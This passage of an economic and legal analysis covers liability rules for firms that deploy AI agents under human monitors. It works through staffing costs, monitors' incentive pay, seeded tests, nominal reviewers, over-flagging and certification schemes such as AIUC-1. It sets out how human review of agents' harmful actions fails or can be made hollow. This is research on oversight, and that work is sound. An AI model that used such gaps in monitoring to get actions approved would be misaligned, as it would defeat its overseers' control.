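| Safe harbour for following a named standard | The minimum in the standard | The cheapest the standard allows | Those the standard names | Proof of compliance | Too much, unless the standard limits it |
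| Defence for second-order precaution | Enough to prove a reasonable workload | Middle, if courts require it | Those that courts know to require | Breaks, training, workloads and seeded tests | Too much |

Two people working at the middle threshold would approve 3.6 harmful actions a day between them. If only the monitors were liable, each would owe $9,000 for a day's work that pays $500. They could not pay, so customers would go without compensation and the firm would have little reason to hire more people. Monitors who understood the risk would demand far higher wages or block every doubtful action.

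A negligence rule works better, because the firm can avoid liability by spending another $1,000 a day on monitors. It works less well for precautions that courts overlook. Suppose a better automatic check would cost $2,000 a day and stop one more harmful action, saving customers $5,000. A strictly liable firm would buy the check, but under negligence, a firm that already met the court's standard would save nothing by buying it.

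But strict liability works only if the firm pays for the harm it causes. If only one injured customer in ten made a claim, two monitors at the middle threshold would cost the firm $3,800 a day in wages and damages, and four would cost $4,200, so the firm would keep two. A firm with too little money to pay large claims has a similar incentive, which is one reason Weil and colleagues favour compulsory insurance for some uses of AI.

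The effect of a safe harbour depends on what the standard measures. Suppose the standard requires monitors to stop 70% of the harmful actions they review. Four monitors at the middle threshold would comply, but so would two at the strict threshold, for half the wages. The firm would choose the cheaper arrangement, which stops 4.2 of the ten daily harmful actions instead of 5.6. A better standard would measure the share of all harmful actions that the automatic check and the monitors stop together.

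Employers usually pay for their monitors' lapses, and this rule can reward a firm for showing its monitors fewer harmful actions. A defence for second-order precaution could correct that problem. Suppose courts treat every miss by a monitor as negligent but accept either the middle or the strict threshold as reasonable. With four monitors and the middle threshold, the firm pays $2,000 a day in wages and $12,000 in damages for the harmful actions they approve. With two monitors and the strict threshold, it pays $1,000 in wages and $9,000 in damages. The second arrangement saves the firm $4,000 a day, although more harm gets through.

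In *Liability for Lapses*, Cooter and Porat (2008) argue that their defence would make people less likely to choose precautions that reduce lapses but increase the overall risk. They also count the lighter burden on the activity as an advantage. The lighter burden is a drawback when a firm's agents endanger outsiders, because the firm would again ignore the remaining harm.

### When the developer shares the liability

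A deployer's incentives also depend on how much the developer has to pay. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) illustrates this with a system such as a partly self-driving car. The more autonomous the car is, the less often its user has to intervene, but the less attentive the user will be when intervention is needed.

| Autonomy | Chance that the user must intervene | Harm per intervention | Development cost | Total cost to society |
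|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

Each intervention also takes effort from the user, valued at 40. High autonomy is best for society, but if users pay for all the harm and the manufacturer sets a price that everyone will accept, it earns 11 from the low-autonomy version and 7 from the high-autonomy one, so it builds the low-autonomy version. If the manufacturer pays for the harm instead, it loses 1 on the low-autonomy version and earns 1 on the high-autonomy one, so it builds the high-autonomy version.

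But the manufacturer could then earn 2 by raising the price and selling only to the 75% of users who understand how inattentive they are. The rest undervalue the system and would go without it. In a later version of the model, people who recognise their own inattention try harder when they bear more of the liability, so moving all of it to the manufacturer has another drawback.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh similarly find in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that making the operator of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. This supports making the invented firm pay for understaffing, which it can correct, more than it supports making the firm pay for a mistake that the agent's developer hid from everyone.

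### Why attention costs more as agents improve

Any rule that relies on monitors depends on firms being able to motivate them. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that motivating monitors becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a more general model that includes theirs as a special case.

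In this model, an AI system is wrong with probability p. A person can accept its output without checking or try to find an error, but the employer can't see how hard the person tries. The person knows p and chooses the level of effort that best balances pay against the trouble of checking. Pay depends only on whether the final result is correct and can never be negative.

Suppose reading a flagged action carefully costs a monitor $1 worth of effort and catches half of the harmful actions. Approving without reading costs nothing and catches none. The firm pays a bonus R for each correct decision. If a share p of flagged actions is harmful, careful reading raises the chance of earning the bonus by p × 0.5, so it is worth the effort only if

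R × p × 0.5 ≥ $1.

With losses of $5,000, the figures would be as follows.

| Harmful share of flagged actions (p) | Bonus needed for each correct decision | Average bonus paid per review | Average loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $19 | $250 |
| 1% | $200 | $199 | $25 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $1,999 | $2.50 |

When 1% of flagged actions are harmful, a careful monitor earns an average of $199 per review, and one who never reads anything earns $198. Nearly all the money rewards decisions that would have been correct anyway. In this example, the bonuses cost more than the losses they prevent when fewer than about 3% of flagged actions are harmful. More elaborate bonuses, such as a large payment for a month without mistakes, can slow the growth in cost as harmful actions become rarer, but Yin and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on correct results can stop it.

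Without the assumption that pay can't be negative, the firm could motivate the same monitor with a $200 fine for each harmful action approved, which would cost a careful monitor only $1 per review on average. This is how personal liability is supposed to work. But when p is 0.1%, the fine would have to be $2,000, and careful monitors would still pay it for half of the harmful actions they reviewed.

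The firm could also pay monitors only for the harmful actions they stop. With p at 0.1%, a monitor who reviewed 100 flags a day would then earn a $2,000 bonus about once every 20 days, which would be hard to live on. Yin and colleagues propose rewarding people for finding errors the employer has planted, a form of seeded test. If 2% of reviews were seeded tests, a $100 bonus for each one caught would be enough. The same monitor would earn about one bonus a day, at an average cost of $1 per review, however rarely the agent made real mistakes. The firm would also have to penalise wrongful stops, since a monitor who blocked everything would otherwise collect every bonus.

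The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says firms might also respond to Bastani and Cachon's paradox by delaying better AI, dropping human oversight, or preferring less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans had already shown in theory that a firm may invest less in an AI system's reliability when it wants people to keep making an effort (*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, 2020).

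Keeping people skilled may also become harder as the AI fails less often. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn from cases in which the AI fails and forget when they leave the work to it. To maintain their skill, they have to work on a share of cases equal to γ / (φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If φ is ten times γ, this share rises from 50% when the AI fails in 10% of cases to 91% when it fails in 1%. The share would be smaller if people also learned by checking correct results.

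The model of pay assumes that monitors can stay attentive if they want to, but rewards in vigilance experiments helped only briefly. Bonuses are therefore more promising for monitors who approve by reflex than for those who are exhausted. In the *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) experiment, changing people's incentives improved their joint performance with AI, but it also increased their mental load, and they completed fewer tasks. At the invented firm, slower work would mean longer queues or more monitors.

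### Perverse effects and possible remedies

If the law makes whoever approved an action liable, a firm can protect itself by hiring a reviewer whose job is to catch mistakes but who has no realistic chance of doing so. One person reviewing all 400 flags at the middle threshold would have 54 seconds for each. If that person alone were liable, the firm could shift responsibility for up to $40,000 of loss a day for a wage of $500. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that compulsory human oversight can provide false assurance when reviewers cannot check the work. It also cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

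Tying liability to workload would remove much of the benefit a deployer gets from a nominal reviewer. The deployer alone could be liable whenever it gave a monitor more flags than a set limit. That limit should come from seeded tests at that workload, with a mix of easy and difficult actions, because a firm could otherwise declare that everyone can review 400 flags a day.

Firms may also flag almost everything to have a record that they warned someone. A company that sells an automatic check has the most to gain from this, because it doesn't pay the monitors. At the loose threshold, its check would flag nine of the ten harmful actions. The company could then blame the invented firm's two overloaded monitors for stopping only 1.35 of them.

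Requiring firms to record catch rates would expose this problem, particularly if the records also included the number of flags per monitor and an estimate of how many harmful actions got through. Firms would need random audits to make that estimate. Courts could then give little weight to a warning that nobody had time to read.

Testing can create legal risks too. If seeded tests show that monitors miss 45% of harmful actions, a customer can use the results to argue that the firm knew its staffing was inadequate. A firm that never tests has no such results to disclose, so it may prefer not to know how much its monitors miss, as U.S. Bank did when it stopped its below-threshold tests.

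The law could bar the use of test results as proof of fault if the firm acted on them within, say, 90 days. Regulators should still be able to see the results. The protection should be conditional because it would otherwise shield a firm that found a serious problem and did nothing. Courts could also treat a failure to test as evidence of carelessness, which would make it risky to avoid testing. Firms have less reason to avoid testing under strict liability, because they owe the same damages whether or not they knew about the danger.

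### What insurers and certifiers ask

Insurers can influence monitoring before anyone sues by charging less to firms that take precautions. Weil and colleagues compare this to the discounts that car insurers offer for safe driving. An insurer could also charge by the number or value of agents' actions, which would give firms a reason to limit how much their agents do as well as to take more care.

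The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes the requirements of its standard, AIUC-1. The standard requires firms to restrict unsafe actions by their agents, have outside experts test those restrictions at least every three months, and keep logs. But flagging high-risk outputs for human review and providing a way for people to intervene in real time are optional. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control.

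A firm could therefore earn the certificate without having anyone review its agents' actions. This may be sensible for some agents, since reviewers often catch little. For firms that choose the review requirement, a copy of the control on myctrl.tools lists written criteria for high-risk outputs as core evidence, and assigning reviewers and tracking their response times as supplemental evidence. AIUC-1 sets no minimum catch rate or maximum workload, so if lawmakers made the standard a safe harbour, a firm could satisfy it with a nominal reviewer or none.

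AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board goes further than its standard in some respects. It recommends testing whether staff can pause an agent, and recording human approvals and overrides. It also suggests tracking how many financial actions an agent can take, their maximum value and speed, and how long it takes to detect and reverse mistakes. An insurer could use these figures to measure activity. AIUC acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in firms buying outside assurance, and says that certification neither guarantees safety nor transfers a firm's responsibility.

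Other schemes also focus mainly on whether oversight is possible. HITRUST, which certifies security controls, suggests assessors confirm that a person can evaluate an AI system's outputs and intervene in its actions. An organisation might meet that test with a nominal reviewer who has a working stop button. By contrast, *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, enough time and adequate training, and to log the reasons whenever a reviewer overrides an AI decision. An insurer could make this advice a condition of cover by asking for the number of flags per monitor and the results of seeded tests.

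### Theory and observed behaviour

Most of these predictions come from models of rational firms and workers. Even the experiments by Yin and colleagues, which used real survey and protein data, assumed that workers would respond to pay as they do in the model. Direct evidence shows that people approve dangerous commands, that incentives can change how they use AI, and that one bank stopped tests whose results it disliked. But no published study appears to have measured whether deployers hire more monitors, change their thresholds or give agents less work when their liability changes.

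*Insuring the Fallback* (2026) reports that the European Commission formally withdrew its proposed directive on civil liability for AI in October 2025, so researchers can't study how it would have affected the design of monitoring. They could still study the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states are adopting at different times, by comparing how developers change their agents' approval prompts and default permissions in countries that adopt it early and late. However, many developers sell the same product everywhere, which could limit the comparison.

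A study of deployers would need the number of agent actions, flags per monitor, catch rates and losses at each firm, before and after a change in the law. Courts see only the losses that lead to lawsuits. An insurer that covered many deployers could collect all four figures, including from firms that had not yet had a serious accident.
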